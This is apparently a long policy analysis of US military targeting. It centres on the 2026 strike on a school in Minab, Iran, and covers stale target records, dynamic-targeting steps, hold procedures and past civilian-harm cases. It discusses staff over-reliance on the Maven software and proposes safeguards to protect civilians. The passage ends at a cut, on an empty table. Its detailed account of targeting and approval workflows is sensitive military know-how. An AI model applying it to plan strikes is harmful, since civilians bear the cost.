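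The public evidence is uneven. Anyone can examine the satellite images, but almost everything known about what happened inside the headquarters comes from anonymous officials. Harici, Aydogan, Straight Arrow News and several other outlets were all retelling CNN's report of July 7, which relied on three people, so an investigator should count much of the coverage as one report.

#### The imagery

In 2013 the school building and the base were part of one compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. The New York Times found that watchtowers near the building were gone, three entrances opened to the public, a sports field was painted on the asphalt, and the walls were painted blue and pink. Harici reports that images from December 2025 show dozens of children playing in the yard.

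There was also plenty of evidence outside the imagery. Reuters' visual investigation *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* showed that the school had a website and years of activity online. The school also appeared in Iranian business listings.

The age of the images can't be the whole explanation. The images behind the strike were seven years old, according to a New York Times report that The Decoder cites. If that is right, they dated from about 2019, three years after the fence went up, so anyone who compared them with the record should have had reason to doubt it.

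The site also kept changing. Newswav reports that a nearby clinic got its own wall between 2022 and 2024, so an analyst who had corrected the records for the whole block in 2019 would have needed to review them again.

#### The note of 2019

In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed that the site had changed and logged this in a digital tool. The tool was not connected to the main target database, so the note never reached the people who chose targets. In March, Albergotti had described analysts who either missed the public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. The later reporting on the note makes the second explanation seem more likely, at least for one analyst, and shifts part of the blame from how people read images to where they could record what they saw.

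Senator Tim Kaine wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in July that the school "continued to be revalidated" as a legitimate target after the analyst's warning. Kaine (2026) asked what formal procedure analysts have for reporting a concern about a target and what review must follow, and set a deadline of August 14 for the answers. If reviewers did approve the record repeatedly, each approval would have made it look more current without anyone checking whether it was accurate.

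Repeated revalidation is easier to understand if the whole compound had a single record. The blogger dolos, in *27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets*, guesses that it did, under one basic encyclopedia number. A reviewer could then have correctly confirmed that the site was still an IRGC naval base and approved the school along with it. But the school may have had its own record. The New York Times reported that the DIA's target coding labeled the school building as a military target, though a single code for the whole compound could have had the same effect. The unpublished report should settle which explanation is right. This matters for prevention because the remedy for a single record is to check each building separately, whereas a separate record for the school would mean that someone misidentified the building itself.

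#### From the DIA to Central Command

The DIA passed the building to CENTCOM with that label. Officers there, who were responsible for checking the DIA's data, used it to create the strike coordinates. When that data is old, intelligence officers are expected to update it with imagery or data from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which supplies and examines satellite pictures. In March, investigators did not yet know whether the DIA had newer information or who had failed to verify the old data, according to The New York Times.

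With three organizations involved, each could assume that another had done the check, as the planners assumed in 1999. As Just Security points out, a legal review based on the outdated classification would not have exposed the error. No one from CENTCOM's civilian-harm team, which the Pentagon had cut from ten people to one, reviewed the site.

#### The warnings and the queue

CNN's three sources said senior commanders approved strike lists despite database warnings that some of the intelligence was years out of date. Two said the commanders did so for "expediency", in the rush to supply targets for the opening of the war, and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school. CENTCOM declined to comment, citing the investigation.

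This doesn't show that any commander knew about the school. According to Aydogan's summary of the CNN report, much of the intelligence behind the war's opening targets was more than ten years old. Warnings must then have been common, and a commander who sees them on a large share of targets learns little about which ones to doubt. This doesn't justify ignoring every warning, but it is a good reason not to rely on warnings that people can dismiss.

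Analysts had thousands of records to update and could not finish before the strikes began. They started with moving targets and sites that posed an immediate threat to US forces. They gave fixed sites, including the IRGC facility beside the school, lower priority and did not update those records. This order makes sense for hitting the enemy, because an outdated report on a launcher means a wasted missile, but it makes less sense for protecting civilians. A strike on a launcher's old position may hit an empty field, but a strike on a building that has changed hands will probably hit its new occupants.

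The order would have done less damage if commanders had kept sites whose records had not been refreshed off the first day's list. The naval base was a fixed target. The IRGC navy could threaten shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, and planners wanted to paralyze Iran's forces before Tehran could respond. Those were serious reasons to strike the base on the first day, but they did not justify striking every building on the block without rechecking it, especially since the United States was choosing when to start the war.

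If an analyst needs ten minutes to compare an old image of a target with a new one and search the public record, checking a thousand targets would take about 167 hours, or one working day for 21 people. The New York Times reports that the DIA and the geospatial agency have dozens, even hundreds, of analysts at the combatant commands. Ten minutes is a guess, large compounds would take much longer, and those analysts had other work in the last days before the war. But even if the check took several times as long, it would still have been feasible for a force that had years to prepare and a few weeks to finish.

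It is still unclear whether either of the two final safeguards was used. CENTCOM reviewed targets before the operation, but The Decoder reports that nobody has established whether it requested the optional vetting. It is also not known whether anyone asked for a computer comparison of images in the last 48 hours.

### The part that AI played

People first suspected AI. CENTCOM was using the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting and planning software, which drew on Anthropic's language model Claude. Within three weeks, reporting suggested a different cause. On March 11 The New York Times quoted officials who thought human error was a likely cause and new technology an unlikely one. A week later Albergotti argued that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because software can compare far more images and documents than people can. By Albergotti's account, the base was a deliberate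 target from a list that people had compiled over decades, and the military used AI mainly to identify unknown or moving targets.

In September the Los Angeles Times published a different account, from officials directly involved in the Pentagon's investigation. They said some CENTCOM personnel had relied too much on the AI in Maven. Staff had entered the school site into Maven with its uncorrected classification, and it was among the targets recommended for the first day. Assembling and assessing lists of proposed targets had taken staff hours in earlier conflicts, but before the attack on Iran they did much of that work in several minutes.

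The same officials said that some personnel expected Maven to flag stale information or inconsistencies in the intelligence, though it isn't clear why. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company isn't responsible for the quality of the data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that no evidence shows its software to be at fault. Palantir has since added a function that looks for such problems.

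The March and September accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest, and both can be true. The March account dealt with whether software had mistaken a school for a base. Nothing published since shows that it did, and the wrong classification was years older than the war. The September account deals with how the wrong record was handled later, when people worked through the list in minutes and some of them believed the software was checking things they had not checked themselves. The September sources were also better placed, since they had taken part in the investigation, whereas Albergotti relied on former officers and people who knew aspects of the campaign. But officials at a command under scrutiny may find it convenient to put some of the blame on a contractor's product, and the contractor has an obvious interest in its answer.

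Albergotti's argument that AI could have caught the error is plausible, but it does not show that the system in use was set up to do so. A staff officer who has read that software can spot changes in satellite images may assume that their own software is doing it. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts told the Los Angeles Times that users' understanding of such tools often differs from the contract. A command can prevent this confusion with little effort by giving every user a short written list of the checks that the software does not perform.

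Just Security also warns that a system which takes in old target codes without verifying them may give them "a false aura of analytical confidence". An analyst who sees "last checked 2013" in an old database might hesitate, but the same building in a ranked list of recommendations looks freshly analyzed. It is not known how far this affected anyone in February, but an investigator can test it by asking to see the screen as the approving officer saw it and checking whether it showed the age of the record.

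Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's AI program Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. The law also places this duty on the command.

### Verification and the law

In September the United Nations' fact-finding mission on Iran reached the same conclusion in legal terms, finding that the United States had not done all it feasibly could to check whether the school was a military target. The mission judged that this "went beyond negligence" and found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. The Pentagon declined to comment on the report, according to the Los Angeles Times.

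The analysis in Just Security, which relies on the preliminary findings, also faults the verification but is more doubtful that there was a war crime. The building was a fixed site visible in commercial imagery, so a record many years out of date is hard to reconcile with doing everything feasible to verify the target. But a war crime under the statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge, and nobody in the chain appeared to have known that the building was a school. The analysis considers dereliction of duty under American military law a more realistic charge because a prosecutor would not have to prove intent to hit civilians.

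The disagreement is partly about what information the commanders had. Just Security considered command responsibility unlikely without evidence that someone had specifically warned commanders that the classification was wrong. The database warnings CNN later reported come closer to such evidence but fall short, because a message that a record is old gives notice of a risk, not that the building is a school. The UN mission's phrase "beyond negligence" fits a commander who knew of the risk and went ahead anyway, but a prosecutor would need to know who saw which warning, and that record is not public.

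### What a sound currency rule would contain

A command could write a currency rule, meaning a rule on how old a record of a fixed target may be, on a single page. The rule would begin with a maximum age for each type of site, counted from the newest observation of how people use the building. The arithmetic from the start of this section gives a way to set the limits. If a command will accept one wrong record in a hundred at the age limit, the limit depends on how often sites of that type change use. The rates here are notional:

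| Type of site | Share changing use each year | Maximum age |
|---|---|---|
| Bunker deep inside a guarded base | 1% | 1 year |
| Depot in open country | 2% | 6 months |
| Building on the edge of a base, beside a town | 10% | 5 weeks |
| Rented or shared building in a town | 20% | 16 days |

A command can estimate its own rates by checking a random sample of old records against new images and counting how many sites have changed. One in a hundred may also be too many, since it allows up to ten wrong buildings in a list of a thousand. The limits determine which records staff must refresh first. They don't replace the check in the last 48 hours, which should be compulsory and always compare a new image with an old one.

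When a record passes its limit, the software should refuse to put the target on a strike list until someone enters a new observation of the target's use, with the date and source. Opening the record or confirming that the building still stands should not be enough. An analyst's doubt should also block a target, whichever tool the analyst recorded it in. Until the databases are linked, a person must search the other tools before a target goes forward. In a compound, the block should apply to each building.

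Commanders will object that a block could stop a campaign on its first morning. That objection is fair if most of the records are old, so the rule needs an override. One named officer should be able to lift the block for only one target at a time, giving a written reason and stating what staff did check. At two minutes each, 300 overrides would take ten hours, so an inspector could tell from the times alone that an officer who signed 300 in an hour did not consider them individually. The daily number of overrides should also go to the next higher commander, who can decide whether to find more analysts or strike fewer targets.

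Finally, staff should search open sources in the local language, starting from the coordinates rather than the name in the record. Online maps, business directories, school and clinic websites and social media would cover most cases. In Minab such a search would have found the school. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts suggest having software compare each target with services such as Google Maps and refer mismatches to a person. A command worried about revealing its interest in a site can download data for a whole region well in advance and search its own copy.

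Open sources also have errors. A new clinic may not be listed yet, and an enemy could invent a school website to protect a headquarters. A search that finds nothing should therefore never count as evidence that a building is military, and a search that finds a school should put the target on hold until someone has examined the location. Years of images showing children in the yard are much harder to fake than a website.

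## Designing the fast procedure

Staff can't prepare as fully for a vehicle that may leave ten minutes after it appears as they can for a building. A good fast procedure therefore settles in advance whether vehicles of that kind are lawful and useful targets, and who may approve a strike on one. Staff can then use the few minutes they have to determine whether this vehicle is of that kind and who is standing next to it.

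The procedure began as a way to speed up coordination. The U.S. Army's *Targeting*, a 1997 manual written for several services, recommended steps for "time-critical targets" that more than one part of a joint force could find and attack. U.S. Joint Forces Command (2002) then published a handbook on rapid engagement, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff later renamed "immediate" targeting "dynamic". The military restricts distribution of the specialist manual, ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022), so outsiders must rely on the joint doctrine of 2018.

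### The six steps

The Joint Chiefs of Staff divide dynamic targeting into six steps, each of which should answer a different question for a reviewer:

| Step | What staff do | Question it should answer |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Detect something and decide whether to look further | Is this a possible target, and does it need the fast route? |
| Fix | Confirm its identity and position, and estimate how long it will stay | What is it, where is it and how long do we have? |
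| Track | Keep watching it | Is this still the same object? |
| Target | Validate it, check the law and the no-strike list, estimate civilian harm, and decide | May we strike it, and who approved? |
| Engage | Pass the order and watch for changes | Is the approval still good? |
| Assess | Make a first report of the result | What did we hit? |

At the find step, staff can send a possible target back to deliberate targeting, keep examining it, discard it, or add it to the no-strike list. An inspector should count how often they send targets back, because a command that never does so is probably using the fast procedure out of habit.

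The fix step matters most. None of the six steps includes vetting, the intelligence check that agencies may perform on a deliberate target. Even so, the Joint Chiefs begin the target step by having operations staff confirm that "vetted entities" meet the commander's criteria. Positive identification at the fix step therefore has to serve as vetting too. If staff get it wrong, the lawyer and the commander will review a misidentified target.

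Allies may identify targets at different stages. In a reservation to NATO's targeting doctrine, Italy states that dynamic targeting is the only kind in which positive identification always belongs to the execution phase, where forces acquire it at the fix step (NATO, 2016). In a coalition strike, one nation's crew could assume that another nation's staff identified the target earlier. An investigator should ask both the crew and the staff who identified the target and when.

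An identification is valid only while the target is tracked without a break. If a drone is following a white car that staff have identified and the car passes under a bridge, the white car that comes out the other side may be a different one. The Joint Chiefs say that staff who lose a track will probably have to repeat the fix step, and perhaps the find step too. A log that shows a break in the video but no new identification is therefore a serious finding.

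The Joint Chiefs also note that an aircraft with both sensors and weapons may complete the first five steps by itself, with much less coordination. This is the fastest arrangement, but it can leave one crew to find the target, identify it and act on its own conclusion. A command that allows this should still have someone outside the aircraft compare the coordinates with the no-strike list.

### Where the time can come from

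The U.S. Army says that dynamic targets "still require confirmation, verification, validation, and authorization", but in less time. Most of the time saved should come from doing steps in parallel. The Joint Chiefs allow staff to start or even finish the target step during the earlier steps.

Take a notional vehicle and some notional times:

| Task | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Identify the vehicle | 7 |
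| Look for civilians | 5 |
| Compare the location with the no-strike list | 1 |
| Estimate civilian harm | 4 |
| Clear the airspace and warn neighboring units | 8 |
| Get legal advice | 3 |
| Decide | 2 |

These tasks take 30 minutes if they are done one after another. But different people can identify the vehicle, look for civilians, check the list and clear the airspace at the same time. The estimate of harm can't start until the search for civilians is done. Those two steps take nine minutes together, and the other three tasks are finished by then. A lawyer who has listened from the start may need one minute instead of three. The decision takes two minutes and a last look at the site takes one, which brings the total to 13 minutes.

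Leaving out the no-strike check would not have made this any faster, because the check takes one minute while other people are busy for nine. Leaving out the identification would not have saved time either. An officer who says there was no time for a check should have to show that everyone else was waiting for it. The time saved depends on having enough people and sensors. If one analyst does all the work with one camera, the process will again take nearly 30 minutes, and there will be real pressure to skip something.

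A command can shorten coordination and paperwork a good deal without losing any protection, because doing so doesn't change what anyone knows about the target. Units can agree on boundaries in advance and keep an open line to each other. A recorded voice log can replace a form, and someone can write up the reasons after the strike.

Three checks have to be complete before approval, however short the time: identification, the no-strike comparison and a search for civilians. They depend on where the target is and what is around it now, so no earlier work can replace them, though better sensors may make them quicker. If they can't be finished, the strike has to wait. The one exception is for troops under attack, who may have to fire back before anyone at headquarters can help but must still identify what they are firing at.

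A match with the no-strike list should end the fast procedure. According to one of the reservations in the NATO doctrine, a place may be listed for policy reasons, so attacking it would not always break the law. That is a fair legal point, but a watch officer with four minutes cannot work out why a building was listed, so the question should go to a higher headquarters.

Staff can simplify the collateral damage estimate if the simple version errs toward counting too many civilians. For example, they can prepare tables in advance that assume every house is full at night. Counting only the people visible on a screen is also quick, but the estimate will be too low wherever people are indoors.

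### What commanders can decide in advance

The main tool is a decision matrix for time-sensitive targets, which the Joint Targeting School's *Student Guide* lists among the standard targeting products. Each command fills in its own. A notional one might look like this:

| Target type | Identification needed | Who may approve | Refer upward if | Approval ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile launcher about to fire | Live imagery and one other sensor | Duty officer at the air headquarters | Civilians or a listed site are nearby | After 5 minutes, or if the track breaks |
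| Missile launcher on the road | Live imagery, with no break in the track | Air component commander | It enters a town | After 5 minutes, or if the track breaks |
| Senior enemy commander | Sight of the person and an independent source | Joint force commander | The person is in or near a home | As soon as observers lose sight of the person |

Each row in the matrix lists a type of target that the commander and the lawyers have already considered. The identification column matters more than the name of the type, because their earlier review doesn't establish whether the vehicle on the screen belongs in that row.

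Authority to engage time-sensitive targets should go, as the Joint Chiefs recommend, to the headquarters that has the best information and can talk directly to the crew. The joint force commander must state how much risk to civilians and friendly forces is acceptable, so that the officer on the spot doesn't have to guess. Commanders can delegate or withhold their approvals, and the Joint Chiefs expect coordination to be slower and more detailed in a limited operation than in a major war.

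A delegation should be in writing and should name the post, the target types, the area, the most civilian harm the holder may accept, and the date it expires. Otherwise, whoever is on shift tends to take on the authority. An investigator should ask for this document early, because it shows whether the person who approved the strike had the authority to do so.

For other targets, the U.S. Army uses an attack guidance matrix, which has a column for when to attack:

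- "Planned" means at a set time or event. If a long time has passed, staff should track or re-confirm the target first.
- "As acquired" means when a sensor detects it, in order of priority if there are several.
- "Immediate" means ahead of everything except time-sensitive targets, even if a unit has to break off another attack.

All three labels concern timing and priority, and none removes a check, but a tired officer could easily read "immediate" as permission to skip the review. The manual's sample matrix marks even printing facilities "as acquired", though some may be civilian businesses. The matrix also has a remarks column, where the manual suggests noting limits such as those on collateral damage. A careful command would list the minimum checks there, next to the label.

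No-strike overlays show protected sites on the map display, so checking a target against them takes seconds. The overlays help only if the crew and the headquarters both have the current version. Legal advice is also faster if a lawyer analyzes each target type beforehand and sits in the operations room during the event. The lawyer then has to consider only the facts of that event.

This preparation makes a force faster as well as more careful. The Field Artillery Association's *Maintaining the Purpose of Targeting Products for Effective Execution in the JAGIC* (2024) warns that leaders who treat targeting as purely dynamic take longer to coordinate and lose important targets in the meantime.

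### Who may invoke it, on what evidence and for how long

Doctrine is vague about which targets qualify for the fast route. The Field Artillery Association's *Deliberate versus Dynamic Targeting* criticizes the manuals for not explaining what an "unanticipated" target is. The word could cover a listed type of target that turns up in an unexpected place, or a type that the commander never considered. The matrix applies in the first case, but in the second nobody has done the advance work, so the decision should go to a higher commander who can do it properly.

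A junior officer watching the video is best placed to notice that time is short, but may also be the person most convinced that the target is valid. The sensible compromise is to let any watch officer request the fast procedure and have a different person, who holds engagement authority, accept or refuse. The request should include one sentence on what will happen if the command uses the slower procedure. "The launcher is raising its missile" is a good reason to move fast, "we may not see him again" is a weaker one, and "the list closes at six" should not count because it is only an administrative deadline.

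The evidence should come from the current event and concern the target itself. Locating a phone, car or house linked to a person is not the same as locating the person. In open country, clear live imagery of a missile launcher may be enough. Among houses, a command should require a second, independent source, because an error there is likely to kill people. This rule will let some real targets escape, but a looser one would be hard to defend after the experience of Iraq in 2003.

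Approval should expire when the facts behind it change: when the track breaks, the target moves, someone arrives or a new report contradicts the identification. It also needs a time limit, since nobody may notice the change. Suppose people walk into the area at random, on average once every 20 minutes. The chance that someone has arrived *t* minutes after the last look is

1 − e^(−*t*/20)

That gives 5 percent after one minute, 22 percent after five and 39 percent after ten. The figures would be lower on a quiet road and far higher outside a market. A command can watch similar places for a day, count arrivals, and use the counts to set its limits. When an approval expires, staff need to look at the site again and tell the approving officer what they see, but they don't need to start from the beginning.

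The advance decisions should also expire. A target type that was dangerous in the first week of a war may no longer matter in the fifth, and a delegation made for one offensive should end when that offensive ends.

### The leadership strikes of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, the United States launched 50 rapidly planned air strikes at Iraqi leaders. Human Rights Watch, in its report *Off Target*, found that none of them killed the intended person. Its researchers examined four and counted 42 civilian dead:

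| Place and date | Intended target | Civilians killed |
|---|---|---|
| Al-Dura, Baghdad, March 20 | Saddam Hussein | 1 |
| Al-Tuwaisi, Basra, April 5 | Ali Hassan al-Majid | 17 |
| Al-Mansur, Baghdad, April 7 | Saddam Hussein | about 18 |
| Al-Karrada, Baghdad, by April 8 | Watban, Saddam's half-brother | 6 |

The al-Mansur strike best shows the effects of haste. US intelligence had reportedly intercepted a satellite phone and concluded that Saddam Hussein was meeting others there. Bombs hit the site 45 minutes later. The flight took about 12 minutes, which left about 33 to interpret the information, prepare the mission and get a decision. A Defense Department official told Human Rights Watch that staff had not made an adequate collateral damage estimate because of time constraints.

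The identification was even weaker. According to the manufacturer, the phone's reported position was accurate only to within 100 meters, an area of 31,400 square meters. The bombs had a published accuracy of 13 meters, so they could reliably hit a chosen house, but the phone's position couldn't show which house to choose or who was holding the phone. A human source reportedly confirmed the tip but was wrong.

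Major General Stanley McChrystal, then on the Joint Staff, told reporters during the war that fleeting targets still got an accelerated legal review and that they "all fit into pre-thought out criteria". Both statements may well be true. A lawyer could have confirmed in seconds that Saddam Hussein was on the list. The decisions made in advance settled whether the United States was allowed to attack him, but evidence was missing on whether he was there.

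More time for the collateral damage estimate would not have fixed everything. In Basra, staff apparently did make an estimate, which seems to have allowed for heavy civilian harm because al-Majid was considered so valuable a target. That reasoning works only if he is likely to be in the building. If a leader has perhaps one chance in ten of being present, a commander who weighs the full value of killing him against civilian lives overstates the expected advantage tenfold.

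Nobody tracked the success rate while the strikes were going on. If each strike had even a one-in-ten chance of success, the chance of 50 failures in a row would have been 0.9^50, or about half of one percent. Ten failures would have been reason to suspect that the method worked less than a quarter of the time. But damage assessment couldn't keep up with the strikes, and a senior official at Central Command told Human Rights Watch that the process was "broken". An Air Force study of Afghanistan, published that August, had found no mechanism for measuring how well time-sensitive targeting performed. A command should suspend the fast procedure for a target type after a number of failures set before the first strike.

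### The Kunduz hospital, 2015

On October 3, 2015, an American AC-130 gunship fired on a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The crew was supporting US and Afghan forces and meant to hit a Taliban-held building about 400 meters away.

General John Campbell, who commanded US forces in Afghanistan, announced the military's findings that November. The crew had taken off early to help troops reported to be under fire, without the usual briefing or the no-strike data that would have identified the hospital. Equipment failures then cut some of the aircraft's communications. When the target's coordinates pointed to an open field, the crew looked for a nearby building that matched the verbal description and chose the hospital.

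The headquarters could still have prevented the attack. About a minute before firing, the crew sent it the coordinates of the building they were about to attack. The headquarters had the no-strike list, which included the hospital, but nobody noticed that the coordinates matched the hospital's. The hospital's staff reached the military by phone about 12 minutes into the attack, but the firing continued.

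In the Kunduz strike, an aircraft left without its no-strike data and a headquarters didn't compare two sets of coordinates. These were failures of procedure, and checking for the data and comparing the coordinates would have taken very little time. In the Lieber Institute's *U.S. Strike Cells* (2022), Wes Bryant, a retired Air Force sergeant who used to direct air strikes, attributes the strike to the fog of war. The confusion was real, but it doesn't explain these failures. A command can require a crew that has skipped its briefing to say so by radio, and require the headquarters to read back the result of its no-strike check before anyone fires.

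### Self-defense in Syria

A strike cell is an operations room that gathers video and intelligence and directs air strikes. In December 2021 The New York Times reported on Talon Anvil, a secret American strike cell that carried out a large part of the air war against the Islamic State. According to people who had worked with it, the cell often sidestepped procedures meant to protect civilians.

The cell reportedly avoided the longer approval process by wrongly classifying strikes as self-defense. The US rules of engagement allow forces to defend themselves and their allies against an attack or an imminent threat of one without going through that process, which Bryant says can take hours, days or even weeks. According to the Times, the cell came to describe nearly every strike as self-defense, even when the target was miles from any fighting. The New Arab's *Secret US military unit 'killed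 civilians' in anti-IS operations in Syria, Iraq* summarizes the effect as less verification and less oversight.

The consequences included civilian deaths, which The New Arab reports rose each year and alarmed intelligence officials. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser, put civilian casualties at ten times the level of similar missions in Afghanistan. Times reporter Dave Philipps said in an interview carried by WVAS that one bombing in 2019 may have killed as many as 70 women and children. The military disputed that, and an Army review released in May 2022 counted four civilian deaths and found no violation of the law of war.

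Bryant's article is the fullest public defense of strike cells. It correctly argues that distance is the wrong test, because a column of armed trucks or a gun within range can threaten friendly forces from miles away. Bryant's third example, an enemy commander coordinating attacks, is less convincing. Almost any active commander fits that description, so the category would have no clear limit. The rules also let a commander declare a group hostile, after which forces may attack its members without waiting for a threat. If the target was a member of such a group, the strike would have been lawful without a claim of self-defense, and the main advantage of making that claim was speed.

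The two accounts also disagree about who approved strikes. The Week, summarizing the Times report, says authority lay with the highest-ranking enlisted Delta Force operator on duty. Bryant says enlisted personnel have never been the final approval authority and that a senior officer always approves a strike or delegates the power to a subordinate commander. The unit's written delegations and strike logs would settle this. Bryant knows how such cells are supposed to work, but the Times had sources who worked with this one, so the newspaper's evidence about what this unit actually did is more direct.

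To close this gap, a command can require every self-defense claim to state who was in danger, from what, and how soon. It should also report to its superiors each week what share of its strikes were justified as self-defense. If that share is close to 100 percent while most friendly troops are behind the front line, someone should review the files for those strikes.

### The Kabul strike of 2021

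On August 26, 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the Kabul airport. Intelligence indicated that another attack would involve a white Toyota Corolla. Three days after the bombing, a US drone struck a car in Kabul. The military described the strike as self-defense, and officials first said the car had been carrying explosives. The strike had in fact killed ten members of one family, up to seven of them children.

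The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, reviewed the strike and reported that November. He blamed errors in execution, confirmation bias and poor communication, and found no violation of the law. Observers had followed the wrong white Corolla for about eight hours and interpreted the driver's actions as preparation for an attack. The driver worked for an American aid group. Video also showed a child at the site about two minutes before the launch, though Said stressed that a viewer would have had to be looking for it.

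Only the last two minutes of this decision were rushed. Eight hours is long enough to find out who owns a car or what organization uses the building it stops at, but the staff spent that time collecting more observations and fitting them to their first idea. As far as the public findings show, nobody was assigned to argue that the driver was innocent, a role Said recommended for the future. The check in the last two minutes should be simpler, with one person who only watches for civilians and can stop the strike with a single word.

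An investigator should measure the time from the first suspicion to the strike. If staff had hours before the deadline, the investigator should also ask what was feasible during those hours.

### Does the fast route harm more civilians?

Unplanned strikes probably do harm more civilians than planned ones, though the public data are poor. Human Rights Watch found that in Iraq in 2003, strikes on preplanned fixed targets apparently caused few civilian casualties, while strikes aimed at Iraqi leaders killed dozens of civilians. In a 2008 report on Afghanistan, it found only one planned strike with civilian casualties in each of 2006 and 2007. Nearly all the strikes that killed civilians were unplanned, often in support of troops in a firefight.

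The strikes in these comparisons differ in more than speed, since leaders hide in cities and soldiers call for urgent help when they are losing. In Iraq, strikes on forces in the field were also dynamic, but Human Rights Watch found no civilian deaths from them except those caused by cluster bombs. A tank in the desert is easy to recognize and has few civilians nearby, unlike a man in a Baghdad house. The fast route was so dangerous in 2003 because it was used in crowded places on evidence that couldn't show who was there. Deliberate targeting doesn't guarantee civilians' safety either, as the strike on the school in Minab showed.

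A Joint Staff study, which the Department of Defense describes as covering air and artillery strikes from 2015 to 2017, examined whether delegating engagement authority had increased civilian casualties. According to the Soufan Center's *Civilian Casualties and the Struggle for Transparency*, it concluded that delegation was not a major factor during the campaign against the Islamic State. The Lieber Institute article quotes the study's finding that delegation did not "directly cause" any increase. This is reasonable evidence that a lower-ranking officer can approve strikes safely if the checks stay in place. The study doesn't address what happens when a unit uses a category that avoids those checks, and it ended before the 2019 bombing.

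A legislator's staff could get better figures on civilian harm. The Department of Defense's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection With United States Military Operations* concentrates on operations that the department believes harmed civilians. Calculating a rate also requires the number of strikes that harmed no civilians, broken down by type (deliberate, dynamic or self-defense) and location (town or open country). The harm figures also need outside checking. Khan (2021), in *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes*, found flawed intelligence and faulty targeting in the military's own files on civilian deaths.

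The military counters that people also die when strikes are delayed. Bryant writes that without quick self-defense strikes, enemy forces survive to fight again and American and allied soldiers die. This is plainly right for troops under fire, and a procedure that made them wait for a board would be indefensible.

The case for a fast procedure depends on how soon the danger will arrive. Suppose staff are wrong about one target in five, ten more minutes of watching would expose three-quarters of those errors, and each error would kill eight civilians. Waiting then saves 0.2 × 0.75 × 8 = 1.2 civilian lives on average. If a missile launch would kill five people, waiting loses more lives than it saves only when the chance of a launch in those ten minutes is above 24 percent. The chance is above that for a launcher raising its missile, and probably below it for a parked one. This calculation can't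 make a strike lawful when the identification falls short of reasonable certainty, but it shows why a request for faster review should include evidence of the threat.

The argument is weaker for targets that are merely fleeting. The officers who approved those 50 strikes treated each sighting as their last chance, but by mid-November 2003, 40 of the 55 most wanted Iraqis had surrendered or been captured or killed, all after major combat ended. American troops held the country by then, and without an occupation there might not have been a second chance.

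## Holding a target back, and review after the strike

"Delayed review" can mean a hold before a strike or an inquiry after one. During a hold, the strike is postponed while someone checks the target, so staff can still prevent a mistake. An inquiry can't help the people already hit, though it may protect others if the command changes its standards in response. When a policy commits staff to reviewing a target "later", an inspector should ask whether that means before or after the strike.

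### What triggers a hold, and who can lift it

Staff hold a target because they doubt the facts or because nobody present has the authority to approve it.

The checks already described raise doubts about the facts when a report is too old or imprecise, two reports conflict, or a database carries a warning. When staff defer an engagement, the U.S. Army has them keep tracking the target, set decision points and change what the sensors are looking for. If nobody watches the target or tries to answer the open question, the information only gets older during the hold.

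The manual gives three examples of factors to weigh when deciding whether to engage a target at once: its importance compared with other targets, the risk it poses to friendly forces, and its dwell time. All three concern what could be lost by waiting. A command should also weigh the chance that the target is wrong, or busy staff will hold back only the targets that seem unimportant.

Targets held for lack of authority are mostly sensitive targets, which go to the Secretary of Defense or the President for approval under the Sensitive Target Approval and Review procedure. Targeting officers prepare and submit these targets, and civil affairs officers help identify them.

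Senior officials can judge whether a strike is worth the diplomatic damage or the expected civilian harm, but they are badly placed to judge who is in the building, and their approval doesn't resolve doubts about that. The information also gets older while staff wait for approval, so they need to repeat the identification when it arrives. A unit may also send a target to a higher headquarters only because it lacks a suitable weapon, and an investigator shouldn't mistake that for a review.

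Anyone who sees a problem should be able to place a hold, but few people should be able to lift one. Whoever places the hold should write down a question that someone can answer, such as "Does anyone live in the north building?", because an instruction like "Check the compound" has no clear end point. A hold over facts should end only when a new observation answers the question and someone other than the person who nominated the target agrees that it does. As with outdated records, a commander may need the power to override a hold in writing, but not when the identification falls short of reasonable certainty.

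### What happens when the time runs out

A hold needs a time limit, or the command will build up a queue that nobody reads. It also needs a default outcome in case the time runs out before anyone has answered the question.

Suppose staff hold back 100 targets that someone has doubted, of which 20 are wrong, and reviewers run out of time on 40 of them at random. Those 40 will include about 8 wrong targets and 32 genuine ones. The force will strike the 8 wrong ones if the default is approval, and lose or postpone the 32 genuine ones if the default is no strike.

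The 32 valid targets held back outnumber the wrong ones that default approval would let through, and a commander may feel their loss more. But some of the 32 will turn up again, and approval by default has a worse flaw: it protects least when reviewers are busiest. If they run out of time on 90 targets instead of 40, about 18 of the 20 wrong ones go through. An officer who wants a strike can get it by waiting for the review time to run out. If unreviewed targets are held instead, that officer has a good reason to find the reviewers another drone.

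If a hold becomes an approval when it expires, it only delays the strike, because the passage of time is not evidence about the target. An expired hold should instead go to a higher officer, and the strike should stay blocked until that officer decides. This keeps reviewers from blocking a target indefinitely by doing nothing. The separate rules for self-defense should apply when troops are under attack.

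The Pentagon already uses part of this arrangement for equipment. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo in September 2026 to speed up approvals of counter-drone systems, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The memo gives each approval hurdle an owner, a deadline and an escalation route. If an authority hasn't answered within 30 days, the requester must notify the Secretary's front office. An unanswered request is therefore escalated without being approved, and the same rule would suit targets.

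The memo also requires a signed explanation for any rejection. If the same rule applied to targets, a tired officer would find it easier to approve a strike than to reject it. A rule for targets should therefore require a signed reason for both decisions.

### A hold with a timer

In the earlier hypothetical case of the radar truck, a drone's sighting at 13:48 met the standards, but a listening post placed the signal 900 meters away at 13:55. The staff set the hold to end at 14:18, when the drone's report would reach its 30-minute age limit and they would no longer have a report that met the standards.

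| Time | What happens | Status |
|---|---|---|
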